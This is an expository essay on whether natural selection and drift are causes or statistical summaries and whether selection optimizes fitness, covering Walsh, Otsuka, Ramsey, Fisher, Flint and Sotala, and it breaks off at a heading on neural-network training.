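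On Huneman's account, there is selection for a trait if, without it, the organisms that have it would not have been likely to outreproduce the others, and the trait would not have become more common. One of his examples is *Pareas iwasakii*, a snake that pulls snails out of their shells. Most snails' shells coil to the right, and the snake's teeth differ between the left and right sides of its mouth. Masaki Hoso and colleagues found in 2007 that the snakes took longer to handle left-coiling snails and failed to eat them more often. Related snakes that don't specialise in snails have symmetrical teeth.

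Some aquatic arthropods, a group that includes crabs, have also evolved lopsided feeding parts for eating snails. Huneman argues that a biologist will naturally see a common cause in the two cases, but that statisticalists can see only a common result, because the physical encounters between predator and prey are different. Statisticalists could answer that both cases involve a difference in growth rates, as those of dark moths and dark squirrels do, but so does every case in which a type has spread, whatever the reason. The snakes and the arthropods have something more specific in common, which is that lopsided feeding parts helped them eat snails that mostly coil the same way.

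Luck makes the account harder to state. A fast gazelle may survive because lightning killed its slower rival, so it might have survived even if it had been slower. In a small population, all the fast gazelles might fall into a hole by chance. Huneman therefore applies the counterfactual to a large set of imagined populations that start with the same mix of types and vary in size. There is selection for speed if the fast type wins in more of these populations than it would without its speed.

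By the earlier approximation for asexual types, a type with a 1% advantage eventually takes over in about 73% of populations of 100, compared with 50% without the advantage. The trait therefore makes a difference across the set of populations, even though the fitter type loses in about a quarter of them. Under drift alone, the trait would not affect how often its bearers take over. For Huneman, this difference objectively distinguishes selection from drift.

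However, on Huneman's account, speed explains why fast gazelles win more often across the whole set of populations, but it may not explain why they won in the one that actually existed. The account also doesn't show that properties of populations are causes. Each bill is worth a dollar and each gazelle runs at some speed, so only the effect, an average or a frequency, belongs to the group. Huneman's view is therefore closer to Glennan's than to Millstein's, and he acknowledges that he and Glennan reached very similar views independently.

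### Whether biological practice can decide

Scientific theories are underdetermined when rival theories fit the same observations. Cernea (2024), in *Causalism versus Propensionism in the Philosophy of Biology*, argues that philosophical accounts of a science can also be underdetermined, if they fit equally well with what its scientists do. His example is a disagreement among philosophers who all think that selection is causal. Otsuka, Jeler and others hold that differences in traits directly cause differences in reproduction, while Brandon, Pence, Ramsey and others think that a proper explanation also needs probabilistic propensities to survive and reproduce. Cernea has found no application of the theory of natural selection in which one view gives a better explanation than the other, and concludes that only further philosophical work can advance the debate.

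He calls the first group "causalists", a narrower use of the word than in the larger dispute. He doesn't extend his conclusion to statisticalism, because he thinks the differences there go much deeper and underdetermination is probably not useful for understanding them. But he suggests that the deadlock between the two groups may mean the statisticalist challenge is stronger than its critics think.

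The idea seems to fit the disagreement between Millstein and the defenders of individual-level causes better. If someone releases a predator that catches B organisms more easily, both sides expect A to become more common, and they can agree about which organisms died and why. They disagree over whether A's increase was caused by the difference between the types or by the abilities of the individual organisms. It is hard to imagine a field study or cage experiment whose result would depend on who is right.

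In the dispute between Otsuka and the statisticalists, by contrast, what biologists need to know to make predictions does bear on whether they can do without causes. A biologist who forecasts antler size only by counting the offspring of large-antlered and small-antlered stags can get the wrong answer.

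## Whether selection depends on how a population is described

In 2007 Denis Walsh accepted that selection and drift appear to be causes by most plausible tests, since they make some outcomes more probable and experimenters seem able to intervene on them. He wrote that causalists and statisticalists differ only over whether to grant the quantities in the models the "honorific" of being causes. *Walsh on Causes and Evolution* (Northcott 2010) starts from this concession because it leaves Walsh having to show why such quantities are not causes.

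Walsh argues that if *x* causes *y*, it does so however we describe them, but that a population can be undergoing selection under one description and not under another. If both claims are true, selection isn't a cause, and the same argument applies to drift.

### Eight years of weather

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the second claim with an imaginary population of ten H organisms and ten T organisms, which reproduce asexually once a year and then die. In a warm year each H leaves six offspring and each T leaves four, and in a cool year each H leaves four and each T leaves six. Warm and cool years are equally common in the long run, but a study of the population happens to cover six warm years and two cool ones.

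| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | warm | warm | warm | cool | warm | warm | cool | warm |
| Frequency of H | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

Each warm year multiplies the ratio of H to T by 6/4, or 1.5, and each cool year divides it by 1.5. The two cool years cancel two of the warm ones, so the ratio ends at 1.5⁴, or about 5.06 to 1, which is a frequency of 0.84. (Walsh and colleagues print 0.88 for year seven, which would fit a warm year instead of the cool one they specify. The final figure is right.)

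On one model, this is selection, because H organisms averaged 5.5 offspring over the eight years and T organisms averaged 4.5. A constant advantage of that size would have raised H's frequency to 0.83, very close to the actual result. On the other model, it is drift, because the two types do equally well in the long run and we should expect no change. H spread because these eight years were an unrepresentative sample of the weather. If warm and cool years are equally likely, the chance that at least six of eight are warm is about 14%.

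Walsh and colleagues regard both models as correct. The selection model explains why the change was predictable given the growth rates, and what this population has in common with others whose types differ in the same way, but projecting it over a century would be misleading. The drift model fails for these eight years but should do better over other periods. They conclude that selection and drift are model-relative, meaning that a population undergoes either one only relative to a chosen model.

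The two models contradict each other only if we leave out which years their figures cover. H did better than T over these eight years, and the two do equally well over many years. People who use different models will also agree about what would have happened in other circumstances, for example that H would have ended at 0.69 if one of the six warm years had been cool.

They can still disagree about whether to call the rise selection or drift, and the answer depends on how we define the terms. On Millstein's definition, the rise was selection in every year, because the organisms' sensitivity to temperature affected how many offspring they left. If drift is a departure from the expected result, as Brandon holds, the answer depends on whether the expectation takes the actual weather into account. In this example, drift seems to depend on the choice of model under Brandon's definition but not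 under Millstein's.

### Counting the same tosses in tens

In 2007, Walsh compared drift to tossing a fair coin. In 100 tosses, the share of heads is usually close to half, but if we divide the tosses into ten sets of ten, the share within a set is often far from half. By analogy, drift is weak in a whole population and strong in each of its parts. Walsh argued that a causalist must therefore say that drift is both strong and not strong in one population.

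Northcott replies that this would follow only if the strength of a cause in the whole had to match its strength in the parts, and many causes don't work that way. He imagines 100 labourers pushing a rock for a pharaoh, in ten groups of ten. Their pushes add up, so we can calculate the total force from the groups. But if the pharaoh is annoyed by uneven pushing, his annoyance may not add up in the same way. When everyone in five of the groups pushes with a force of 40 units and everyone in the other five with 60, no single group annoys him, but the whole workforce does. Unevenness still causes his annoyance, even though there is none within any group.

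Northcott also says that effort could vary a lot within every group but little in the workforce as a whole, which would match the coins more closely. This is impossible if he means ordinary variance, because the variance of the whole is the average variance within the groups plus the variance between the groups' averages. However, his argument requires only that the parts and the whole can differ, which is true.

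The comparison is weaker in one respect, because the pharaoh reacts to different things when he inspects a group than when he inspects everyone, while counting the coins in tens changes nothing about them. Northcott answers that we are explaining two facts about the coins. The sets of ten often stray far from half heads because each contains few tosses, and the hundred tosses together don't because there are many of them.

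Northcott adds that even philosophers who think causes are independent of description, such as Donald Davidson, accept that causal *explanations* depend on it. Explaining why a window broke on Tuesday rather than Wednesday is different from explaining why it broke rather than cracked, although both explanations concern the same event. Northcott thinks causalists need only claim that selection and drift causally explain evolution. He points out that Walsh, when arguing against the view that all the causes lie in individual organisms, also defended only the independence of population-level explanations.

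Northcott proposes a reconciliation on this basis. Causalists would give up the comparison with Newtonian forces, which always add. They would also accept either that causation depends on description or that selection and drift are causally explanatory without being causes. The second option concedes much of Walsh's position, since he denied that selection and drift are causes.

### When every part goes one way and the whole goes the other

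In 2010 Walsh restated the argument using Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of a population reverses in the population as a whole. Sober suggested a biological example to Northcott, based on his own work with David Sloan Wilson on altruism. The figures here are invented.

| | Altruists | Young per altruist | Selfish organisms | Young per selfish organism | Altruists' share before | Altruists' share after |
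|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80 | 3 | 20 | 3.5 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Group 2 | 20 | 1 | 80 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Both groups | 100 | 2.6 | 100 | 1.9 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

As in Price and Hamilton's analysis, altruists become a smaller share of each group but a larger share of the whole population, because most of them live in the group whose members receive the most help.

Walsh appealed to the sure-thing principle to argue that causes cannot reverse in this way. The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated the principle with a businessman who is considering buying a property before an election. If he would buy knowing that one party will win, and also knowing that the other will, he should buy without waiting for the result. Judea Pearl gave a version for causes. If an action makes an outcome more likely in every part of a population, it makes the outcome more likely in the whole, provided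 that the action doesn't change how the population is divided.

The altruism example shows why the principle applies to causes but not to correlations. A census average weights each group by the number of altruists in it. To find the effect of altruism on an organism's own reproduction, we should instead pick an organism at random, make it altruistic or selfish, and leave it in its group. Each group then counts equally, because the groups are the same size.

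Census average: altruists 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6; selfish organisms 0.2 × 3.5 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.9

After an intervention: altruist 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.0; selfish organism 0.5 × 3.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.5

Altruism reduces an organism's own reproduction in both groups and in the whole population, as the principle requires. Only the census average reverses. Altruism also helps the organism's neighbours, and this explains why group 1 grows faster.

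### Gillespie's small populations

Walsh then needed to show that fitness violates the principle. His summary of the argument for the Konrad Lorenz Institute names the relevant feature of fitness, which is that it depends on the mean and variance of reproductive output and on population size. This comes from work by the geneticist John Gillespie in the 1970s. For a type whose members vary independently in how many young they leave, he found that

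fitness ≈ mean number of offspring − variance in number of offspring / *N*

where *N* is the population size. Suppose a risky type averages 1.05 offspring with a variance of 1, and every member of a steady type leaves exactly one. In a population of 10, the risky type has a fitness of 1.05 − 0.1, or 0.95, so it loses to the steady type, whose fitness is 1.00. In a population of 100 its fitness is 1.05 − 0.01, or 1.04, and it wins. The two types are equally fit when *N* is 20.

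For example, a single risky organism can be expected to decline in frequency in a small population but increase in a larger one. Suppose it has a 52.5% chance of leaving two young and otherwise leaves none, which gives a mean of 1.05 and a variance of almost exactly 1. Among nine steady organisms that leave one young each, its type's expected frequency in the next generation is 0.525 × 2/11, or about 0.095, down from 0.100. Among 99 steady organisms, it is 0.525 × 2/101, or about 0.0104, up from 0.0100. Additional young also increase the population's total, so gaining one adds less to a type's share than losing one takes away. This difference matters most when the total is small.

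Suppose 100 organisms are divided into ten groups of ten, each with five risky and five steady members. The expected frequency of the risky type falls from 0.50 to about 0.485 in every group, but rises to about 0.51 in the population as a whole. Walsh argues that the hundred organisms and the ten groups are the same population described in two ways. If differences in fitness caused evolution, they would favour the steady type in every part and the risky type in the whole, contrary to the sure-thing principle. He concludes that fitness isn't a cause.

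### Ten ponds or one lake

In *Why the Causal View of Fitness Survives* (2011), Otsuka, Turner and colleagues argue that Walsh misuses both Pearl's principle and Gillespie's model. They say he confuses ordinary probability with Pearl's causal probability (the distinction that separated the two averages for altruists) and ignores what population size means biologically.

Pearl's proviso, that the principle applies only when the relative sizes of the groups stay the same, seems to explain what goes wrong. Suppose that all five risky organisms in one group of ten have two young each, and all five in another group of ten have none. The risky type's frequency is then 10/15 in the first group and 0 in the second, an average of 0.33. But of the 20 young in the two groups together, 10 are risky, a frequency of 0.50. The average is lower because it gives the groups equal weight, although the risky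 type's success made the first grow to 15 and its failure made the second shrink to 5.

Which group size is right depends on the biology, because *N* in Gillespie's formula is the size of the population in which the young compete. If the organisms live in ten separate ponds, each with food for ten young, *N* is 10. Every pond then contributes ten survivors to the next generation however well its risky members did, and the risky type's expected frequency in the whole population is 0.485. If the ponds are connected into one lake where all the young compete for food for 100, *N* is 100 and the expected frequency is 0.51. Describing the separate ponds as one lake would therefore give the wrong forecast, 0.51 instead of 0.485.

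If no food shortage follows and we only count the young, both expected frequencies are correct. They are two ways of summarising the same births, and choosing one over the other makes no organism better off.

Otsuka adds that geneticists have worked since Fisher and Wright to estimate population size, and have argued over the true figures, which would make little sense if size depended on description. They usually estimate the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one. The earlier population of 100, in which a few parents left most of the young, had an effective size of 25. The fruit fly experiment also supports Otsuka, because Dobzhansky and Pavlovsky could not have made the cages with 4,000 founders vary as much as those with 20 by describing the founders as 200 groups of 20.

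Real populations are seldom divided as neatly as frogs in separate ponds or animals in cages. If frogs occasionally move between ponds, neither 10 nor 100 will be quite the right population size, and the better approximation may depend on whether the biologist is interested in one generation or a thousand. Still, the rate at which frogs move between ponds is a fact about the frogs, so one model can be better than another.

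### More organisms or a larger share

In *Much Ado About ‘N’othing*, Grant Ramsey (forthcoming) raises a different objection to the same step. Ramsey argues that population size has no effect on fitness, and that philosophers have confused how many organisms have a trait with what share of the population has it. A risky organism can expect 1.05 young whether it has nine neighbours or 99. In Walsh's example, the expected number of risky organisms therefore rises by 5% both in every group of ten and in the whole population, and only the expected change in frequency reverses.

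Ramsey compares fitness to the fragility of a tumbler, which we could measure by how many shards we expect it to produce over a decade. Breaking a tumbler of a very rare colour could noticeably increase that colour's share of all the shards in the world, while breaking a clear one will make almost no difference to the share of clear shards. The share depends on glasses broken in other countries, but that is no reason to deny that fragility explains why the tumbler broke.

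A rare type can therefore seem to have an advantage that it lacks. If a jar holds 90 pennies and 10 dimes, and someone adds one of each every day, dimes rise from 10% of the coins to about 37% after 100 days. Ramsey contrasts this with cases where being rare is a real advantage. Birds that hunt salamanders learn to spot the common colour forms, so salamanders of a rare form are more likely to survive. Here rarity affects survival by changing what the birds do.

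Ramsey accuses Walsh and colleagues of shifting, without saying so, from the claim that population size affects how fast a trait's *frequency* changes to the claim that it affects the trait's *growth*. This may be unfair, since they define trait fitness as a relative growth rate. His argument also weakens their position less than he suggests, because he is defending the fitness of individual organisms, which they already accept is causal. He describes relative fitness, which is closer to what they mean by trait fitness, as a mixture of causal and noncausal components, a description statisticalists could endorse.

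Causalists might think he concedes too much there. Turning ten ponds into one lake would raise the risky type's expected frequency from 0.485 to 0.51. By the interventionist test, then, the size of the competing population affects evolution, even though it doesn't change how many young any organism is likely to produce.

Ramsey also denies that variance reduces fitness when whole generations do well or badly together, as H and T do. Compare a type that always doubles with one that multiplies by 1 or by 3, with equal chances each generation. Both average 2, but the second grows more slowly, multiplying by only about √3, or 1.73, per generation. Ramsey considers this comparison unfair because growth multiplies, so we should compare types with the same geometric mean, which here is the square root of the product of the two multipliers. A type that multiplies by 1 or by 4 has a geometric mean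 of 2 and keeps pace with the type that always doubles. But matching geometric means comes close to choosing the numbers so that both types grow equally fast. Spreading offspring numbers evenly around 2 still slows a type's growth.

### Who chooses the population

Some causalists do not accept that a population's boundaries are independent of researchers' choices. Otsuka reports that Abrams and Ramsey both pointed out in 2013 that scientists may choose which population to study. In *Populations and pigeons*, Abrams (2013) argues that biologists allow themselves considerable flexibility in this choice, citing research on recent human evolution. Some of those studies combine several groups of people to gain statistical power, but a team with less money or data might reasonably study only one group.

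Otsuka replies that scientists do choose how to describe a population, but that causal facts determine whether the description is a good one. Groups can legitimately be combined only if the same causes operate in each, which is not true of the kangaroos and goldfish in his example, and a conclusion drawn from a small group may not hold elsewhere. Suppose a gene that helps people digest milk improves survival among herders but makes no difference to people who keep no animals. A study that combines the two groups will find a modest average benefit, which may be accurate for the combined sample but will mislead anyone who applies it to either group.

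Abrams accepts what he calls a fairly extreme dependence on description, but argues that different descriptions can capture different causal relations in the same population. A study of the herders would then describe one set of causal relations, and the combined study another. He thinks Walsh's argument from the sure-thing principle fails for much the same reason as the earlier argument.

Walsh and colleagues respond with H and T, an example adapted from Walsh's 2013 reply to Abrams. They say a causalist must either accept both models and the contradiction that follows, or arbitrarily reject one and lose its explanation. They cite Abrams as taking the second option, but this does not seem to fit his stated view, which allows both descriptions to be right. They also mention a third option, denying that causes are independent of description, which they call "heroic", citing Northcott.

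Abrams may not need to accept that causation is model-relative if the two models of H and T are consistent. Walsh and colleagues accept that one physicist can explain a motion by citing gravitational and electromagnetic forces, while another cites masses, charges and distances. They don't conclude that causation is model-relative, because the two descriptions are consistent. But they think the two models of H and T are inconsistent, since H is fitter than T in one and the two are equally fit in the other.

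But vernacular fitness, which Walsh and colleagues do not regard as model-relative, is the same in both models. In each, H is able to leave six young in a warm year and four in a cool one, and T the reverse. The models differ only in which years they average over.

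## Natural selection as an optimizer

Biologists often write that natural selection maximizes fitness or optimizes organisms. They may mean that selection produces adaptation, the good fit between organisms and their way of life. They may mean that it raises mean fitness, the average number of offspring in a population. Or they may mean that it aims at fitness, somewhat as an engineer aims at a lighter bridge. Any one of these claims could be true while the others are false.

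The claim about adaptation is the least controversial. In *The purpose of adaptation*, Gardner (2017) describes Darwinism as a theory that explains both how the appearance of design arises and what adaptations are for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Darwin's theory can be used to give a purely causal account of such purposes. Statisticalists can agree, because they accept that long legs spread among wolves by helping them catch prey. But better-adapted wolves may not leave more cubs on average than their ancestors did, for example if the deer also become faster or the forest is already full of wolves.

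### Fisher's fundamental theorem

In 1930, Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. According to the theorem, a species' fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness, which is the variation that comes from the average effects of its genes. An average effect is, roughly, the difference in fitness associated with having one allele instead of another in the present population. Like Li's theorem, Fisher's seems to imply that mean fitness never falls. It came to typify the idea of selection as a force that optimizes fitness, according to *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*.

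If types have constant fitness and don't mutate, mean fitness rises, and *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) shows that it keeps rising until only the fittest of the original types remain. In the running example, it rises from 2.0 towards 2.2 as A replaces B. With mutation, mean fitness can fall. If every organism is an A and one in 11 of the young mutates into a B, the mean falls from 2.2 to about 2.16, although selection doesn't cause this fall.

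Sewall Wright cited Fisher's fundamental theorem to support a picture of selection as hill-climbing. In his "adaptive landscape", each location represents a set of gene frequencies, and its height is the mean fitness of a population with those frequencies. Selection pushes the population up the nearest hill, and chance sometimes carries it across a valley to a higher one. Frank argues in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011) that Fisher never meant his theorem this way. Fisher complained in 1941 that Wright's equation treated selection, which acts on individuals, "as though it were governed by the average condition of the species". In 1958 he wrote that the existence of a quantity that never decreases "is not a general property of natural populations".

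For about forty years, other biologists took the theorem to describe the total change in mean fitness, and thought it held only under special conditions such as random mating. Fisher had insisted it was exact. George Price in 1972 and Warren Ewens in 1989 showed how it could be exact if it covers only the part of the change that comes from shifts in gene frequencies while the average effects of the genes stay the same. Frank (2009), in *Natural selection maximizes Fisher information*, explains that Fisher left out changes in the average effects because he assumed selection did not directly cause them. Fisher thought these changes usually cancel the gain, because each improved organism also faces improved competitors and no species can keep growing for long.

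### When selection lowers the average

The change that the theorem leaves out can be larger than the change it covers. Suppose some members of an asexual population are cooperators, which do work that benefits everybody, and the rest are defectors, which do not. If cooperators make up a share *p* of the population, the numbers of offspring are

cooperator: 1 + 2*p*

defector: 2 + 2*p*

Every organism gains 2*p* offspring from the cooperators' work, and each cooperator has one fewer offspring because it cooperates. The mean number of offspring is *p*(1 + 2*p*) + (1 − *p*)(2 + 2*p*), or 2 + *p*. Defectors always leave one more offspring than cooperators, so they spread, and the mean falls from 3 when everyone cooperates towards 2 when nobody does. If defectors start at 1% of the population, they are the majority after 15 generations and more than 99% after 24.

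The table follows one generation of a population that starts with equal numbers of each type.

| | Share of cooperators | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per defector | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.50 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Next generation, if each type's fitness stayed the same | 0.40 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Next generation, as it actually is | 0.40 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

If each type's fitness stayed constant, mean fitness would rise by 0.1. Fisher's theorem covers this change, which equals the variance in fitness, 0.25, divided by the mean, 2.5. But because there are fewer cooperators, every organism has 0.2 fewer offspring, and mean fitness falls by 0.1 overall.

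Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, conclude that the theorem shows at most a "tendency" of selection to raise mean fitness, which applies if the average effects stay constant. Those effects often depend on gene frequencies, which selection changes. It would be strange to credit selection with raising the mean by 0.1 and blame a worsening environment for lowering it by 0.2. The environment here consists of the other organisms, and it became worse because selection spread the defectors.

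Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, also denies that the new reading of the theorem establishes a biologically meaningful principle of maximization. He stresses that mean fitness can fall even when selection alone changes gene frequencies. This can happen without cooperation or competition. In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran built a two-gene model in which mean fitness falls although each genotype's fitness is constant. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes, so a combination that helps a parent may not reach its offspring, and an allele that is useful in one combination may be harmful in another.

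### Organisms that seem to maximize

Although the population of cooperators and defectors becomes worse off, each defector is doing the best it can, because cooperating would leave it with one fewer offspring whatever the others do. Behavioural ecologists usually have this kind of maximization in mind. They treat an animal as if it were trying to maximize its own fitness, and ask which of its options would be best.

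*Fitness Maximization* (Birch 2017) distinguishes four claims that biologists might make about maximization. Each is about either the mean fitness of a population or the fitness of each organism compared with its alternatives, and about either where evolution stops or which way it moves. Birch argues that none of the four entails any of the others.

Selection can leave every organism with its best option without maximizing mean fitness, and the reverse can also happen. The cooperators are replaced by a population in which every organism has chosen its best option but mean fitness is as low as it can be. In the earlier population, where all the animals with one copy of *G* and one of *g* survive and half of the others die, the frequency of *G* settles at 0.50. At that frequency, 75% of newborns survive, which is the most that random mating allows, but half of all newborns have a genotype that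 is not the best available. Sickle-cell anaemia is a real example, since one copy of the gene responsible protects against malaria and two copies cause the disease.

Peter Hammerstein suggested in 1996 that such situations are temporary. For example, a mutation that put *G* and *g* on the same chromosome would allow the mixed animals to pass on both to all their young. He compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several stops before its final one. Genetic details matter at the earlier stops, while the final stop depends mainly on which characteristics are advantageous. There, no organism could do better by behaving differently while the others stayed the same. The all-defector population already meets that condition, so selection doesn't always raise the mean even if Hammerstein's theory is right.

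The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to give a mathematical basis to the idea that organisms act as if they were maximizing something, in his formal Darwinism project. He represents an organism as having a set of possible characteristics and a quantity to maximize, and proves links between this representation and changes in gene frequencies. One link is that if organisms attain different values of the quantity, the change in each gene's frequency equals the covariance, across organisms, between the gene's frequency in an organism and the value that organism attains.

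Okasha and Paternotte argue that the links don't support the ecologists' assumption. The links hold whether many characteristics are possible for an organism or hardly any. They also hold for the mixed animals, where selection never makes the best genotype universal. They would therefore hold even if genetic constraints were everywhere and organisms were badly designed. In an earlier version, Grafen also claimed that if some organisms fall short of the maximum, there must be scope for selection. The mixed animals appear to refute this, because their gene frequencies have stopped changing. Grafen could maintain the claim only by counting genes that might exist but don't.

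Okasha and Paternotte think biologists could also use the links to find out when selection leads to the best available design, or to define fitness as whatever quantity satisfies the links. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* later extended the project to fluctuating populations. It includes a fundamental theorem but no explicit results about maximizing fitness.

Birch suggests looking for maximization principles that hold under certain conditions, then showing that a particular trait evolved under those conditions. In *The inclusive fitness controversy*, he lists relevant factors, including how stable the environment is, how strong drift is, and how genes affect the trait. This seems the right approach. The success of the ecologists' predictions is evidence that the conditions are often met, but it is evidence about those cases, not about selection in general.

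None of this requires believing that animals, genes or selection have intentions. *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* defends asking what a selfish gene is "trying" to do, as long as the question is used to make predictions and is paired with formal population genetics.

### The charge of reification

Reification is treating an abstraction as a concrete thing that acts. It would be reification to say that the average family went on holiday, if one meant that there is such a family. Statisticalism suggests a similar objection to calling selection an optimizer:

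1. An optimizer acts on something in order to improve it.
2. Selection consists of differences in fitness and changes in averages, which are statistics.
3. Statistics do not act.
4. Therefore, selection is not an optimizer.

The premise that an optimizer acts depends on what optimization is. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) proposes a definition that doesn't mention agents, in which an optimizing system is one that tends to move from a broad range of starting points towards a much smaller set of target states, and continues to do so if disturbed along the way. A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if someone nudges it. A satellite doesn't, because a push changes its orbit and it has no tendency to return.

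Flint denies that an optimizing system needs a part that does the optimizing. A tree grows towards its full size and can regrow after losing branches, but no part of it optimizes the rest. Flint adds that natural selection may explain how the tree came to exist but doesn't drive the tree's growth.

By Flint's definition, the population of A and B organisms is an optimizing system if we ignore drift. A's frequency moves towards 1 from any starting point above zero. If someone removed most of the A organisms when A had reached 0.90, its frequency would start rising again. The population meets the definition whether fitness differences are causes or summaries, so by that definition the first premise of the reification charge is false.

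However, the definition doesn't require anything to get better. The population of cooperators and defectors is an optimizing system too, with the all-defector state as its target. A stricter definition would require a process that, from many starting points, moves a system towards higher values of a definite quantity. Under that definition, selection in this population optimizes the share of defectors but not mean fitness.

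Some populations may have no such quantity. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* gives the example of side-blotched lizards, whose throat colours appear to change in a repeating cycle. A quantity that depends only on the lizards' colours could not keep rising throughout a cycle, because it would return to its starting value when the colours did. Flint's definition could still apply if the population returned to the same cycle after a disturbance, because the cycle would then be the set of target states.

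Evan Hubinger and colleagues used a stricter definition when writing about machine learning in 2019. They defined an optimizer as a system that searches internally for options that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. They counted evolution as an example, but *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* points out that evolution doesn't fit this definition, since nothing in nature explicitly represents fitness.

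A critic replied that explicit representation shouldn't matter, and gave the example of a formula that replaces a guess *y* with

*y* × (1.5 − *x* × *y*² / 2)

If *x* is 4 and the first guess is 0.4, the next two are 0.472 and about 0.498. The guesses approach 0.5, which is 1/√4. Repeating the formula minimizes the error, although no step calculates it. The original argument's author accepted that this part of Hubinger's definition needs changing, and lost confidence in the claim that evolution is unlike other optimizers. The example also suggests that the lack of a written-down goal is a poor reason to deny that selection optimizes anything.

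Causalists can reject the charge's second premise, that selection consists of statistics. If Millstein is right, selection is a process that acts on populations, so calling it an optimizer doesn't treat a statistic as an agent. But selection can be a cause without improving anything. A causalist who thinks that differences in fitness cause evolution must say that those differences made the cooperators' population worse off.

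Another reply relies on the statisticalists' own view that Darwinian selection is causal. Someone who says that selection optimized wolves' legs for running may mean only that slow wolves kept starving, which reifies nothing. The charge of reification therefore applies only to people who say that the quantities in a population-genetic model do the optimizing, and only if they take optimizing to be a kind of action.

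It has more force against the claim that selection *aims* at fitness. The actors in Darwinian selection are wolves, deer, storms and diseases, and none of them aims to make wolves fitter. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* distinguishes between fitness as a description of the mechanism by which useful traits accumulate and fitness as a goal that explains how an organism's parts work together as a whole. An ecologist may treat fitness as a goal in order to predict what an animal will do. Concluding that selection has this goal attributes a purpose to a process, and causalists have as much reason to object to this as statisticalists do.

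### Is fitness a target or a measure?

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI safety, argues that selection optimizes for traits, and that fitness, which measures how strongly selection favours a trait, isn't its target even in a loose sense. He was responding to people who draw conclusions about AI from the claim that evolution optimized humans for genetic fitness and ended up with humans who use contraception.

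His example is a breeder who likes pale moths. She has 36 moths with two copies of an allele for paleness, 48 with one and 16 with none. She breeds all of the moths with two copies, three-quarters of those with one, and half of those with none. If each chosen moth contributes equally, the frequency of the allele rises from 0.60 to 0.675. If each chosen moth passes on 100 copies of its genes, the mean for all the moths, chosen or not, is 80 in the first generation and 83.75 in the next. Mean fitness has risen, but it would be odd to say that the breeder was trying to raise it, because she wanted pale moths and the fitness figures measure how strongly she favoured them.

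Sotala argues that the equations stay the same whether birds or a breeder select the moths. Whatever is selected has higher fitness by definition, so fitness can't be the target of selection. Peppered moths were selected for dark colouring when soot covered the trees, and for light colouring when the air became cleaner. He concludes that selection favours different traits at different times and has no single target.

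One reader accepted most of these facts but denied that the breeder's case is like the wild one. The breeder chooses a colour, and her choice makes pale moths fit. In the wild, the trees' colour determines which moths the birds miss, and the favoured colour changes whenever a different one helps moths survive. The reader concluded that survival and reproduction are closer to being the target than any colour is, and compared this to AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go partly by playing against itself. The best tactics changed as its opponents improved, but the goal was always to win.

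Sotala answered that winning at Go always means ending up with more territory, whereas bacteria may be selected for making a poison and later for not making it. The difference seems smaller than he suggests, since a Go player may also need to attack in one game and avoid attacking in another. But if the reader's constant target, "survival and reproduction," just means leaving more offspring, the charge of tautology returns. If it means vernacular fitness, the target is an ability such as being hard for birds to see. Such abilities differ from one environment to another, so Sotala is right that they don't form a single target.

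*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law* (Frank 2025) separates the same two things mathematically. Frank uses one symbol for a type's actual relative growth and another for its performance, meaning how well it does on whatever we want to improve. The two are equivalent if performance accounts for every force that changes the frequencies. If some constraint interferes, the types that perform best may not grow fastest. Growth always matches the change in frequencies because Frank defines it that way, so only performance can show whether a population is improving.

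Another reader objected that a man could easily have hundreds of children by donating to sperm banks, yet few men do. This is good evidence that humans don't pursue genetic fitness as a goal, and Sotala agrees that they don't. But it is evidence about the organisms that selection produced, and doesn't show whether selection itself was optimizing for fitness, for particular traits or for nothing at all.

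### Being a cause and being an optimizer

Whether selection is a cause and whether it is an optimizer are separate questions. Lightning causes changes in trait frequencies but doesn't move them towards anything in particular. A system can also move reliably towards a target without any single part driving the movement, as Flint's tree does. The two questions therefore allow four positions, and someone holds or could hold each of them.

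| | Selection optimizes something | Selection is not an optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| **Selection is a cause** | Gardner, possibly | Fisher, as Frank interprets him |
| **Selection is a statistical summary** | A statisticalist who accepts Flint's definition | A statisticalist who makes the reification charge |

Gardner plausibly regards selection as both a cause and an optimizer, because he discusses the purpose of adaptations with reference to Fisher's theorem, though he may mean only that selection produces adaptation. Fisher treated selection as something that acts on individuals, and Frank describes the theorem as a law about selection as an isolated force. But Fisher denied that mean fitness generally tends to rise, so he did not regard selection as an optimizer, at least of that quantity.

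A statisticalist can consistently say that selection optimizes something. Matthen and Ariew hold that selection is the adding up of growth at different rates, and growth at different constant rates moves a population towards the fastest-growing type from almost any starting point. That satisfies Flint's definition. The statisticalist only has to deny that selection pushes the population there, in the same way that a swarm's centre of mass does not push the bees.

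Frank's 2025 paper comes close to this position. He calls the Price equation "simply notational", meaning that it rearranges the definition of a change in an average. From it he derives a formula that covers natural selection, Newton's method for finding the best value of a function, and gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. But he describes one term in the formula as a force, so he is probably not a statisticalist. The shared formula shows that these processes have the same mathematical structure, but not that they have the same kind of cause or that the quantity each one improves is specified in the same way.

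## Neural-network training described as selection

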